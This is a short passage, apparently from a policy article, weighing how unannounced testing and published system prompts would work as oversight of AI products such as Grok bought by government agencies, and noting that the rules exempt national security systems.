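Unannounced tests would catch some problems that a published prompt can't reveal, including bias in the weights. They would help X's users less, because none of these rules requires a company to publish its prompt, and an agency would examine the product it was buying, which may run on a different prompt from the @grok bot's. The rules also exempt national security systems, an exemption that probably covers much of the Pentagon's use of Grok on classified networks.
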